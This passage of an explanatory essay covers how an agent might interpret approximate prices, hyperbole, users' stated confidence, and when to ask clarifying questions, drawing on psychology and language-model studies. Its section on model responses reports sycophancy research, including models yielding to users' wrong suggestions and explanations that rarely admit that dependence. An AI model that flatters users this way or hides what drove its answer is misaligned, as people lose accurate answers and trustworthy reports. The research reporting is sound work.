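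The less plausible a price was for an item, the more often people took it as an exaggeration. They were more willing to believe that a laptop cost $1,000 than that a kettle did. They also interpreted round prices less exactly than precise ones such as $1,001. In a second experiment, participants were also told the true price. They thought a buyer who exaggerated it was more likely to consider the item too expensive than a buyer who reported it correctly.

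The model explains this with a listener who imagines a speaker with a goal. The speaker may want to convey the price, an opinion of the price, or both, and may want to give the price exactly or roughly. After hearing the words, the listener considers every combination of price and opinion. The probability of each combination is proportional to

P(price) × P(opinion | price) × Σ P(goal) × P(words | price, opinion, goal)

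where the sum runs over the speaker's possible goals. The first two terms are what the listener already knows about the world, such as what kettles cost and which prices annoy people. Kao and colleagues measured both by asking separate groups of participants.

An example with invented numbers shows how a false statement can be informative. Kettles cost either $50 or $10,000, and one in a thousand costs $10,000. A fifth of the people who pay $50 find it expensive, and so does everyone who pays $10,000. The speaker is equally likely to want to convey the price or their opinion of it. The listener hears "It cost 10,000 dollars."

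A listener who took every statement literally would be certain, after "It cost 10,000 dollars", that the buyer found the kettle expensive. After "It cost 50 dollars", the same listener would see only a 20% chance of that. So a buyer who paid $50, resents it and wants to convey only the resentment does better with "10,000 dollars". In the model, the probability that a speaker chooses a statement is proportional to how well it conveys the speaker's point, so this buyer says "10,000 dollars" in 1/(1 + 0.2), or about 83%, of cases. A buyer who wants to convey the price always gives the true price.

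The listener can now compare two explanations of "10,000 dollars":

- The buyer paid $50 and is complaining, which has a weight of 0.999 × 0.2 × (½ × 0.83), or about 0.083.
- The buyer really paid $10,000, which has a weight of 0.001 × 1 × (½ × 0.83 + ½ × 1), or about 0.0009.

The complaint is about ninety times as likely as the literal reading, so the listener is 99% sure the kettle cost $50. If the item were a watch, and the listener knew that one watch in ten cost $10,000, the same calculation with nothing else changed would make the literal price 55% likely.

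The full model also assumes that sharp numbers take more effort to say than round ones. A speaker who paid $501 and wants to give only a rough idea will say "500", so a listener who hears "500" has to allow that the price may have been $501. This is the halo again, but the model covers only differences of a dollar and can't predict how wide a range "about $1,000" covers.

The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ratings, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. Kao and colleagues adjusted two of the model's settings to fit those same ratings, so the correlation somewhat overstates its accuracy. The results of removing parts of the model are more informative. When the speaker's only goal was to state the exact price, the model took the $1,000 price of the kettle literally. It also interpreted prices the same way for kettles and laptops if every price was equally likely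 beforehand.

An agent could apply the same logic to a shopping request, with "state a limit" and "state a target" as the possible goals. Again with invented numbers, suppose 70% of shoppers have a limit and the rest have a target. Suppose also that only 20% of those with a limit would say "around $1,000", since "under $1,000" is just as easy to say, while 60% of those with a target would. A shopper who says "around $1,000" is then slightly more likely to have a target than a limit, by 56% to 44%, even though limits are more common overall. The real frequencies could favor either goal, and Kao and colleagues didn't measure them.

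### Language models on the same test

*Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with wording close to the original. Their answers correlated with the human ratings at only 0.37 to 0.53. The models tended to take prices literally, even those that people treated as exaggerations.

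The models had information about what an item such as a kettle costs but often didn't use it when they interpreted a statement about one. When Tsvilodub and colleagues asked the models how likely various prices were for each item, the answers had correlations of about 0.9 with people's. Putting those answers, together with the models' estimates of which prices seem expensive, into the formula from Kao and colleagues gave results very close to the human ratings.

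They also reversed the usual effect of round numbers, taking round prices as exact more readily than sharp ones. An agent with that tendency might interpret "$1,000" more strictly than "$1,030", although a user who says "$1,030" has probably thought harder about the amount.

The researchers guided each model's reasoning with a worked example about a toaster said to cost $1,000, which went through the speaker's possible goals and the normal price of toasters. This raised correlations to between 0.56 and 0.60. A shorter example that covered only normal prices produced correlations of 0.60 to 0.77, while one that covered only the speaker's goals produced 0.47 to 0.55. The easiest improvement for a designer may therefore be to have the agent note what the item usually costs before it interprets the user's figure. But because the toaster price was an exaggeration, such an example could also make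 a model too quick to doubt prices that are unusual but true.

Newer models still don't match people's answers. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *COGGYM*, repeated 258 psychology experiments, including this one, with 50 language models. In one item, Fred has bought a new laptop and says "It cost $51." People put about 19% of their probability on $51 and spread most of the rest over prices from $50 to $1,001. Gemini 3.1 Pro put 100% on $51 in all ten runs, and GPT-5.2 put about 80% there on average. Claude Opus 4.7 put 90% to 95% on $51 in half of its runs and rated every price equally in the other half.

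The contrast is smaller than it looks. Wu and colleagues chose the item because the models differed so sharply from people on it, and they call such examples illustrative rather than representative. The method also partly explains the 19%. Participants rated each of the ten prices separately, and the researchers then scaled the ratings to add up to 100%. Someone who rated $51 at 0.9 and the other nine prices at an average of 0.4 would end up with only 20% on $51, even though they thought it was by far the most likely price.

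Across the whole experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro still matched the original human ratings less closely than new participants did. Wu and colleagues report an R² (the square of the correlation) of 0.79 for the answers of 30 new participants and 0.39 for the model. The model's R² corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.6, compared with 0.37 for Gemini 1.5 Pro in the earlier study. This only hints at progress, because the two studies asked for the ratings in different ways. The newest models Wu and colleagues tested date from April 2026, and later ones may do better.

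### When the figure is implausible

Gemini may have been right about Fred. People sometimes buy a laptop for $51 in a clearance sale, and $51 is an odd number to choose for a joke. Its certainty is harder to defend, because an agent that is 100% sure of a figure has no reason to check it.

*(RSA)²* (2025), which extends the approach of Kao and colleagues, sorts statements about prices into literal ones, exaggerations, understatements and rounding. Understatement matters for Fred because a price that is too low can't be an exaggeration of the cost. But both models assume that the speaker chose the number on purpose. Someone typing on a phone may have mistyped the number or used the wrong unit, so an agent needs to consider those explanations too.

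A slip is often a missing or extra zero. If a user asks for "a laptop for editing video, about $100", the user may well mean $1,000, given the mention of video. A wrong or missing unit can look similar. Fred's $51 might be a monthly payment, and "a hotel for about $1,000" might mean per night or for the week. A user in Toronto who writes "$1,000" probably means Canadian dollars, which are worth noticeably less than American dollars.

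Users exaggerate in requests too. A user who writes "I'm not spending ten grand on a laptop" wants a cheap one. An agent that takes the figure literally and records $10,000 as the limit will suggest a workstation for $4,000.

When a figure is far from normal prices, the agent should consider before acting that the user may have exaggerated, made a slip or used the wrong unit, or may have meant exactly what they wrote. It shouldn't change $100 to $1,000 without telling the user, because that multiplies their budget by ten, and some people really are looking for a used laptop at $100. While it is only searching, it can show a refurbished machine near $100 and mention what new ones suitable for video cost. It needs more care before a purchase, especially when the figure is too high. A missing zero usually produces search results that the user can see are wrong, but an agent that acts on an extra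 zero can spend $10,000 before the user notices the typo.

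## Interpreting "I'm 90% sure"

When a user says "I'm 90% sure my flight is on Tuesday," the simplest response is for the agent to adopt 90% as its own estimate. That works if people who say "90%" are right nine times in ten. In many studies they are right less often, and how much less depends on the subject and on how the researchers asked for the number.

### How often people are right

People are well calibrated at 90% if nine-tenths of the claims they make with that confidence are true, and overconfident if fewer are. Judging calibration requires many claims. If a user is 90% sure that a flight is on Tuesday, learning the actual day doesn't show whether 90% was the right figure.

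*Knowing with Certainty* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1977) reports experiments on how often people are wrong when they feel certain. Participants answered general-knowledge questions, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and gave the probability that each answer was right. When they said 100%, they were right roughly 70% to 85% of the time. In another version, where they stated odds instead, answers given at 100 to 1 were correct 73% of the time, and even at a million to one or more, one answer in ten was wrong. Participants trusted their odds enough to accept bets based on them.

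Studies that use trivia questions may exaggerate how overconfident people are. Overconfidence is greatest on hard questions and can turn into underconfidence on very easy ones. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues argued that researchers tend to pick questions on which the usual clues mislead. When they drew questions at random from a natural category, such as pairs of German cities to compare by population, overconfidence nearly vanished. The date of a flight is an easy question for the person who booked it, but most people who know the date simply state it, so a user who adds "90%" has probably noticed some reason for doubt.

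Psychologists call being too sure that one is right "overprecision", to distinguish it from overestimating one's ability. *Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) gives the example of people who are at least 90% sure they scored below 5 on a ten-question quiz, when 20% of them scored above 5. The gap between confidence and accuracy can be much larger when people give ranges. *Overconfidence in probability distributions* (Soll, Palley and colleagues) reports that ranges given with 90% confidence contain the true value as little as half the time.

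In *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern dispute what the results for ranges show, arguing that people asked for a range try to be informative as well as accurate. Someone who puts the population of the United Kingdom between one person and ten billion is certain to be right but has told the listener nothing, so people give narrower ranges than their confidence warrants. People look much less overconfident when researchers ask in other ways. An agent should therefore be more suspicious of "I'm 90% sure we'll be between 40 and 50 people" than of "I'm 90% sure it's Tuesday".

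The excess certainty affects what people do as well as what they say. In *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment*, Mannes and Moore had people estimate quantities when erring in one direction was worse than erring in the other. The less someone knows, the further they should shift their estimate towards the less serious error. Participants shifted less than they should have, given how much they actually knew.

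*Overprecision is a property of thinking systems* (Moore, 2022) attributes overprecision to neglecting all the ways one could be wrong. The user with the flight may remember the confirmation clearly but not consider that the schedule could have changed since. They may also be right that the flight leaves on Tuesday but wrong about the hotel date, because a flight that leaves on Tuesday night can land on Wednesday.

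Expertise alone doesn't prevent overconfidence. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) describes a study of 16,559 economic forecasts made since 1968. The forecasters were 53% confident in their accuracy but right 23% of the time, and when they were 100% confident, they were right about two-thirds of the time. Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports a more favorable result from the same survey. For forecasts up to a year ahead, forecasters' stated uncertainty was on average in line with the size of their errors, but for longer horizons it wasn't. Different measures may explain some of the difference, since the newspaper's study counted how often forecasts were right, while the bank's economists measured the size of the errors.

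People who get regular feedback tend to be less overconfident. Scott Plous's textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* names expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and weather forecasters as groups with little or no overconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts about world events, made by 2,860 people over three years in a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Confidence exceeded accuracy by only about 3%, mostly because of the most confident forecasts. An hour of training halved the excess over the following year, and it was 1% among people who had training and also worked in teams.

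Those forecasters knew someone would score them, and they had months of practice. A user booking a hotel has neither advantage, though they know more about their own travel than most forecasters know about foreign elections. No study cited here measured how often people are right when they say they're 90% sure about their own bookings, so a designer has to start with a guess and correct it using records of how often users were right.

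An agent should be cautious about applying one discount to all of a user's stated confidence. In a 2024 poster, Sophia Li argues that overconfidence depends more on the situation and on how someone asks than on the person. The tasks included baseball forecasts, visual puzzles and guessing weights, and different measures of precision agreed less than they should if overprecision were a stable trait. So a user who is always right about meeting times may still be too sure about prices.

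### Rounded percentages

A user who says "90%" may have 87% or 94% in mind, or no particular number. Words are even less exact than rounded percentages. In studies that Ulmer and colleagues cite, people took "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%.

*Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010), by the economists Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari, proposes using a person's answers to a whole group of questions to estimate how coarsely they round. If someone only ever answers 0, 50 or 100, the method treats their "50" as anything from 25% to 75%. If they use other multiples of ten, their "90" covers 85% to 95%. If they have said "93" elsewhere, their "90" probably means something close to 90%. An agent could do the same with a user's earlier messages, if there are enough of them.

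Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari later found that about half of respondents gave finer answers near 0 and 100 than in the middle of the scale, while about one in twenty did the reverse. A person's "90%" may therefore be somewhat more exact than their "60%".

Rounding matters more at 90% than at 50%. If "90%" could mean anything from 85% to 95%, the user's chance of being wrong is somewhere between 5% and 15%, a threefold difference. The same rounding around 50% would move the chance of error only from 45% to 55%.

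Some people say "50%" to mean "I don't know". The Health and Retirement Study, a large survey of older Americans, has followed up answers of 50% by asking whether the person thought the outcomes were equally likely or was just unsure about the chances, and many said they were unsure. If a user says "it's fifty-fifty that I fly on Tuesday" and means it literally, Tuesday is as likely as all the other days together, but if they mean that they have no idea, the agent has hardly any reason to prefer Tuesday to Thursday.

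"100%" is often not a probability either. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, sampled 100 uses of it from question-and-answer websites. Forty-four were negated, as in "not 100% reliable", and only three expressed complete certainty. They also found "I'm sure" and "it must be" more than twice as often in questions as in answers. People asking for help write things like "I'm sure it's a simple error", which mostly admits that they don't know the answer. Users of an agent are usually asking for help, so the agent should be slow to treat "I'm sure" as strong evidence.

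### Treating the statement as evidence

An agent can allow for both rounding and poor calibration by treating the user's statement as evidence about the flight and working out its own probability. Peter Morris proposed this approach for expert advice in *Decision Analysis Expert Use* (1974). Someone who consults an expert should ask how likely the expert would have been to give the stated probability if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false.

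Dennis Lindley, Amos Tversky and Rex Brown applied a similar idea to people whose probabilities contradict each other, in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (1979). Suppose a user says they're 90% sure the flight is on Tuesday and, a few messages later, 30% sure it's on Wednesday. The figures add up to 120%, so at least one is wrong. An observer can treat both as imperfect readings of what the user knows, as a surveyor treats two measurements that disagree.

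The arithmetic is easiest with odds. Odds of 3 to 1 in favour of a claim mean that it is true three times for every time it is false, which is a probability of 75%. The rule is

odds after the statement = odds before × P(user says "90%" | true) / P(user says "90%" | false)

Suppose a developer has records of many past claims, half of which were true. Users said they were 90% sure of 100 of them, and 75 of those were true. Because the records contain as many true claims as false ones, a true claim was three times as likely as a false one to get a "90%". Hearing "I'm 90% sure" therefore multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 3. If the users had been perfectly calibrated, it would have multiplied them by 9.

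Suppose the flight must be on either Tuesday or Wednesday, and the agent finds a calendar entry that puts it on Wednesday. Such entries are right four times in five, so on that evidence alone the odds of Tuesday are 1 to 4, or 20%. An agent that allows for the user's overconfidence multiplies those odds by 3 and gets 3 to 4, or 43%, so it leans slightly towards Wednesday. An agent that takes the user's "90%" at face value multiplies by 9 and gets 9 to 4, or 69%, so it prefers Tuesday. Neither agent is sure enough to book a non-refundable room, so both should look for the ticket if they can.

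These figures are invented, and real ones would depend on the service. The multiplier also depends on how many claims were true overall. If 75% of all the claims in the records had been true, those made at "90%" would have been no more reliable than the rest, and the multiplier would be 1. A developer who doesn't compare the 75% for "90%" claims with the overall rate will give the user's confidence too much weight.

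The method needs no separate correction for rounding. Some people who said "90%" may have meant 87% and others 94%, but the records already show how often they were right as a group.

Multiplying the odds assumes that the calendar and the user are independent sources, meaning that once the true date is fixed, what the calendar shows has no bearing on what the user says. This is often false. Suppose the calendar shows Tuesday, and the user is confident only because they looked at it a minute ago. The user has only repeated the calendar, so the probability should stay at 80%, but multiplying 4 by 3 would give the agent odds of 12 to 1, or 92%.

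Dependence can also make the agent trust the user too little. A user might write, "My calendar says Wednesday, but they moved the flight, so I'm 90% sure it's Tuesday." This user has already taken the calendar into account. If the agent still multiplies by the calendar's 1 to 4, it counts the entry twice and ends up at 43%, when something nearer 75% would be reasonable. An agent should therefore consider how the user arrived at their estimate before combining it with other evidence.

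### One probability or a range

This calculation produces a single figure, such as 43%. Philosophers and statisticians disagree about whether a single figure is always appropriate, or whether someone with little evidence should have a range in mind, such as "30% to 60%". This dispute is separate from the problem of rounding, which leaves doubt about which number the user had in mind.

One argument for using a single probability is that the agent has to act. Suppose a refundable room costs $20 more than a non-refundable one, and booking the non-refundable room for the wrong date wastes $150. If the user will find out in time to cancel, the refundable room is worth the extra $20 when the chance of a wrong date is above 20/150, or about 13%. An agent that puts the chance between 5% and 15% can't tell from that range which room to book. It still has to book one, and whichever it books, it acts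 as if the chance were above or below 13%.

Being unsure of the probability also makes no difference to the expected cost of this one booking. If the agent thinks 5% and 15% are equally likely, the expected loss on a non-refundable room is the average of $7.50 and $22.50, which is $15, the same as at a flat 10%.

People on this side think some 90% figures are firmer than others. Gregory Lewis argues in *Use Resilience, Instead of Imprecision, to Communicate Uncertainty* (2020) that a person should give their best single estimate and say separately how easily it would change. His example is an estimate of 0.37 from someone who expects that an hour's thought might double or halve it. Rounding the figure to "roughly 0.4" would lose information without telling anyone how firm the estimate was.

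One user may be 90% sure about the flight because they have the ticket in front of them but know that this airline often changes its schedule. Another may be 90% sure from a vague memory of the confirmation email. Only the second user's confidence would change much if they opened the email. An agent that knows why a user is unsure can better judge whether checking is worthwhile.

Defenders of ranges, or imprecise probabilities, reply that a single figure can imply more than the evidence supports. The philosopher James Joyce makes this case in *A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making* (2010). For example, a person may give heads a 50% chance because they know the coin is fair, or because they know nothing about how it is weighted. To distinguish the second case from the first, they could spread their belief evenly over every possible weighting, but this commits them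 to a 1 in 11 chance that the next ten tosses will all be heads, against 1 in 1,024 for a fair coin. Nothing they know supports the figure of 1 in 11, and a different reasonable way of spreading the belief would give a different number. Joyce prefers to keep the whole set of probabilities that the evidence allows.

In *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), the statistician Peter Walley connects such ranges to behaviour. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the flight is on Tuesday. The lower end of a person's range is the most they would pay for the ticket, and the upper end is the least they would sell it for. Someone who knows little might pay up to 70 cents, sell for 95 or more, and do nothing at prices in between. Walley considers this reasonable, and many people seem to think this way. In a later survey about dementia, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari let older Americans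 answer with a range, and nearly half had no exact probability in mind.

Adam Elga's *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) raises a problem for this view. Someone offers a bet that loses $10 if a claim is true and wins $15 if it is false, then immediately offers the reverse bet. Taking both guarantees a $5 profit. But a person whose range runs from 20% to 80% may turn down each bet, because each loses money on average at one end of the range. Defenders of ranges can answer that a person who knows both bets are coming should judge them together, and that a person who declines the first without expecting the second has made no mistake. Elga replies that this makes the value of a bet depend on an offer that has already passed.

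Ranges also have a practical weakness. If an agent starts by allowing every probability from 0 to 100%, including the starting opinions most resistant to evidence, no amount of evidence will narrow the range. Excluding some of those opinions solves the problem, but the designer then has to choose where the range begins and ends, which can be as arbitrary as picking one number.

An agent making a single booking does better with one probability and a note of what would change it. The argument from expected cost is hard to rebut in that case, and Joyce's coin mainly shows that the same figure can have different implications for a series of outcomes. This matters when an agent relies on one user many times. Suppose a user gives ten dates, each at 90%. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten dates are right is 35%. But if the user is equally likely to be someone who is always right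 or someone who is right 80% of the time, the chance is 55%, even though each date is still 90% likely to be right. The agent can handle this by keeping probabilities for both kinds of user, as Lewis's side would recommend, but not if it stores only "90%".

### How models respond to a user's confidence

A language model that reads "I'm 90% sure" doesn't necessarily do any of this arithmetic. In an early test, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-3, then an advanced model, trivia questions followed by the start of an answer, such as "I'm 90% sure it's", and let the model complete the sentence. The completion was correct 57% of the time on one set of questions. That figure measures how often the model was right when its answer started with those words. It doesn't measure how far a model trusts a confident user, because no user had made a claim for the model to believe or doubt. The test also used only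 50 questions from each set, so the figure could easily be 10 points off.

The experiment showed that models had learned odd associations with these phrases. Accuracy usually peaked when the phrase stated a confidence between 70% and 90%, and fell at 100%. Models answered correctly 42% of the time after "I'm certain it's" and 56% of the time after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". Zhou and colleagues suggest that the models were imitating websites where people asking questions sound surer than people answering them.

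*Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani, 2024) tested a situation closer to the flight example. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Simulated users suggested an answer and sometimes added that they were about 80% or about 20% sure of it. In one task, the model read part of a conversation and predicted how it would end, such as whether two negotiators would reach a deal. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost when the suggestion was wrong.

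| Model | No confidence given | "About 80% sure" | "About 20% sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 49.1 | 47.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.2 | 42.2 | 42.5 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 38.5 | 36.3 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2 72B | 21.0 | 20.2 | 17.4 |

The suggestion itself caused nearly all of the loss, and adding a stated confidence changed the loss by less than four points. Such a small effect is a serious failure on a yes-or-no question. Somebody who is 20% sure that there will be a deal is 80% sure that there won't, so a model that relied on their estimate should have moved away from their suggestion. A small effect is more defensible when there are many options. In a quiz with ten choices per question, 20% is twice the chance of guessing correctly, so even a hesitant suggestion is some evidence. On the quiz questions, models lost 2 to 3 points less when the user was 20% sure than when the user was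 80% sure.

Sicilia and colleagues also tested whether a user's stated confidence helps predict when the model's final answer will be wrong. They fitted one formula that included the user's confidence and a standard one that didn't. In the conversation task, when simulated users were right as often as their stated confidence implied, the formula that included confidence explained about 5% of the variation in whether the model was right, and the standard one explained none. When users were right half the time regardless of their stated confidence, neither formula explained much. Stated confidence is useful to an agent only if it is related to accuracy, and an agent can't find that out without records of past claims.

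A user's opinion can be good evidence, so a model that moves towards it isn't always being sycophantic. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari et al., 2025) tries to separate sycophancy from reasonable updating by comparing the probability a model gives in three versions of a question. The first version gives no opinion, the second says that a named third person believes a certain outcome, and the third has the user say "I believe" it. The questions cover the outcomes of conversations, the morality of actions, and what different cultures find acceptable. If the model moves further for the user than for the third person, the extra movement is a sign of sycophancy.

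All the reported models shifted their odds further for the user's belief than for a third person's, but the size of the shift varied widely. In terms of the flight example, the user's belief typically multiplied the odds by about 1.2 in Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.5 in GPT-4o mini and 3.2 in the smallest Llama model. A multiplier of 3 would be right for users as reliable as those in the example, so none of these figures is wrong in itself. In the first two models, a third person's belief produced most of the same shift. An agent should also trust users more than strangers about some things, including their own flights.

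Atwell and colleagues then checked the models against Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. They asked each model for its starting probability and for how likely a piece of evidence would be under each outcome, and calculated what its updated probability should have been. When the user agreed with them, models that had already moved too far on the evidence made larger errors, while those that had moved too little usually got closer to the calculated answer. The errors of the models that had moved too far had to grow, because the user's agreement pushed them further in the same direction. The calculation also leaves out the user's opinion as evidence, so a model that gave the opinion sensible weight would sometimes be scored as less accurate.

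*BASIL* didn't test percentages, but a small trial with one Llama model compared different wordings. "I think" multiplied the odds by about 1.6, and "pretty sure" by about 3. That model at least responded to how sure the user sounded, although the trial can't show whether it responded by the right amount. The models in both studies were small or are now old, so current agents may handle stated confidence better.

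Developers can't reliably catch the problem by reading a model's explanation. Sicilia and colleagues found that only 1.5% of the Qwen2 explanations they examined mentioned that the answer depended on the user's suggestion. A developer could instead have the model estimate the probability from the records before it sees what the user believes, then use ordinary code to apply the multiplier. For the flight, the model would read the calendar and report 20% for Tuesday, and the code would multiply the odds by 3 to get 43%. The developer would still have to supply the 3 and notice when the user's confidence came from the same calendar.

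## Deciding whether to ask

An agent that has estimated a range for "about $1,000" still doesn't know where in that range the user's limit is. By working out what it would do after each possible answer, it can often tell whether asking would help.

### When every answer leads to the same action

The easiest way to decide whether to ask is to check whether the best action is the same at each end of the plausible range. Suppose the user's limit could be anywhere from $900 to $1,130, and the agent has found an $870 laptop that suits the user better than anything else up to $1,130. It would recommend that laptop at either end of the range, so asking about the limit wouldn't change the recommendation. The agent needs to know what is for sale to make this check, so it should usually search before asking about money.

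For a limit, the agent only needs to check the two ends of the range. A higher limit only adds laptops to choose from, so if the best one under the highest plausible limit is also affordable under the lowest, it is the best one under every limit in between. With other numbers, the best option can be the same at both ends but different in between. Suppose a user wants dinner for "about 40 people", which could mean 35 to 50. A bistro charges $20 a head, while a hotel charges $750 for up to 42 guests and $40 for each guest after that. The bistro is cheaper for 35 guests ($700 against $750) and for 50 ($1,000 against $1,070), but the hotel is $90 cheaper for 42. When prices jump like this, the agent should also test numbers in the middle of the range.

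The test works only if the agent has the right range. If the user can spend no more than $850, the $870 laptop is the wrong choice, and the agent won't have asked the question that would have shown this. The test also covers only one number, so the agent may still need to ask whether the user wants a Mac.

### What an answer is worth

An answer may change the agent's action without improving the result enough to justify the question. The value of information is how much an answer is expected to improve the result, before subtracting the burden of asking. Decision theorists such as Howard Raiffa and Ronald Howard developed the idea in the 1960s.

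Suppose the agent has permission to buy and has narrowed the choice to two laptops. Laptop A costs $980 and is worth 100 points to the user, whatever their limit is. Laptop B costs $1,120 and has a better screen. It is worth 160 points if the user's limit allows it, and −40 if it doesn't, because the user would then have a laptop they can't afford. The agent thinks there is a 40% chance that the limit allows B.

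Buying A yields 100 points. Buying B yields 0.4 × 160 + 0.6 × (−40), or 40 points on average, so an agent that has to act now should buy A. If it knew the limit, it would buy B in the 40% of cases where the user can afford it and A in the rest, for an average of 0.4 × 160 + 0.6 × 100, or 124 points. The question is therefore worth up to 24 points. The agent should ask if the harm to the user from the interruption and delay is less than that.

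The calculation changes if the shop will exchange B for A. Suppose a user who makes the exchange ends up with 90 points, 10 fewer than if the agent had bought A first, because they had to send a laptop back. Buying B now yields 0.4 × 160 + 0.6 × 90, or 118 points, and the question is worth only 6, which is the 10 points lost in an exchange multiplied by the 60% chance of needing one.

The table shows how the value of asking depends on the chance that the limit allows B.

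| Chance that the limit allows B | Value of asking, no exchange | Value of asking, exchange possible |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 6 |
| 40% | 24 | 6 |
| 70% | 42 | 3 |
| 90% | 14 | 1 |

If the purchase can't be exchanged, asking is most useful at 70%, where A and B are equally good bets. At 90%, the agent would buy B even without asking, and B would rarely be the wrong choice.

The agent will seldom know these figures well, but it may not need to. If a question takes 10 points from the user and no exchange is possible, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance is between about 17% and 93%, so estimates of 30% and 60% lead to the same decision. If an exchange is possible, the same question is never worth asking, because its value is at most about 9 points. This assumes the user sends the laptop back in time. A user who misses the return deadline ends up with −40 points instead of 90.

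### REVOIR

A language model doesn't come with a table of points and probabilities. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, present a method called REVOIR that has the model estimate them each time it could ask. It works in four steps:

1. The model lists several guesses about what the user wants and scores how well each one fits the conversation. The scores serve as rough probabilities.
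2. To value acting now, the model proposes an action, scores it against each guess and takes the weighted average. If the user will be able to correct the agent afterwards, the model also simulates the correction and a second attempt.
3. To value asking, the model drafts several questions. For each one it picks a guess, simulates how a user with that intention would answer, updates the probabilities, and works out how good its next action would then be.
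4. The agent asks only if asking has the higher value after costs.

In symbols, the agent asks when V(ask) is greater than V(act), where

V(act) = expected reward now + expected reward of a second attempt − cost of the correction

V(ask) = expected V(act) after the answer − cost of reading and answering

If users can't exchange the laptops, V(act) is 100 and V(ask) is 124 minus the points lost by asking. If they can, V(act) rises to 118. The first attempt contributes 64 points from users who keep B, and the second contributes 54 from those who swap it.

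Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions, where a simulated user had one of several meanings in mind. With GPT-5.4-mini, methods that asked questions to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In another version of the test, where the simulated user could correct wrong answers, a small Llama model running REVOIR asked fewer questions than before, and the total of questions and corrections also fell. With every other method, both the number of questions and the total rose.

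REVOIR was also tested on cooking tasks, in which the agent had to satisfy preferences the user hadn't mentioned, such as "use non-dairy milk". It satisfied 56% of the preferences of users it hadn't seen before, about six points more than an agent that always asked. A model trained specifically to ask questions in this test satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR's model had been shown other users' preferences as examples. Without them, it satisfied about 50%, about the same as the agent that always asked, but with one-eleventh of the questions.

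Ordinary reasoning agents did worse at deciding when to ask. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let GPT-5.4-mini reason for longer before each step, it asked fewer questions, and above the "low" reasoning setting it asked very few. Other reasoning models followed a similar pattern. The researchers suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to consider whether another question would help. A designer therefore shouldn't expect an agent to ask about a doubtful budget just because it has more time to think.

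REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can miss useful pairs of questions. Suppose laptop B is worth 160 points if the user can afford it and has room for its larger case, and −40 otherwise. Each condition independently has a 60% chance of being true. If the agent asks about one and the user says yes, B still has only a 60% chance of meeting both conditions, which is below the 70% it needs to beat laptop A. The agent would buy A after either answer, so neither question is worth anything on its own. But both conditions hold 36% of the time, and B then beats A by 60 points, so asking both questions is worth about 22 points.

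Neither test was about approximate numbers, and the results come from simulated users. People who checked the simulated user's decisions to accept or reject an answer agreed with 72 out of 89. Real users may be less patient than simulated ones, or give vaguer answers.

### Asking to reduce uncertainty

Many systems choose questions by information gain, which is how much the answer should reduce the agent's uncertainty about what the user wants. This is easier to calculate because nobody has to rate each outcome, but it can give the wrong priorities. For example, a clear answer about whether the user can afford laptop B gives the same information gain whether the agent thought the chance was 30% or 70%. Without an exchange, though, the answer is worth 18 points at 30% and 42 at 70%, and with an exchange it is worth 7 and 3. Learning whether someone's limit is $1,300 or $1,500 can also remove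 a lot of uncertainty without affecting a choice between laptops at $980 and $1,120.

Rewarding information gain can still teach a model to ask better questions. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of a customer-service agent. The model earned a reward when the user's reply raised the probability that the model assigned to the user's true goal. During training, the simulated user gave details only in response to specific questions, so the model couldn't earn rewards with vague ones.

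Deng and colleagues used τ-bench, a test in which agents handle shop orders and airline bookings. Agents with the trained model completed 17.8% of tasks, compared with 15.4% for agents that had no help with questions. The untrained version of the same model asked about three times as many questions and brought no improvement. When the researchers instead trained the model to ask questions that another language model rated highly, success fell to 13.2%. The gain is small for a test with 165 tasks, but the results suggest that a question can be rated highly without helping the agent complete its task.

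*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) treats deciding when to ask and deciding what to ask as separate skills. It uses questions about company accounts, some of them ambiguous, such as one about a loss figure that doesn't specify which of the two years in the table it means. An older 7-billion-parameter model that could choose whether to ask requested clarification on 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones. After training, it did so on 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones. The training rewarded replies that made the correct answer more likely, with a bonus for asking about ambiguous questions and a penalty for asking about clear ones.

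That bonus would work badly for approximate numbers. "About $1,000" is always ambiguous, so a model that earned a bonus for asking about every ambiguous request would ask about the limit even if the best laptop cost $600. To prevent this, a developer would have to label each case by whether the user's answer would change the purchase, which depends on the laptops available that day.

### Asking the user or checking the facts

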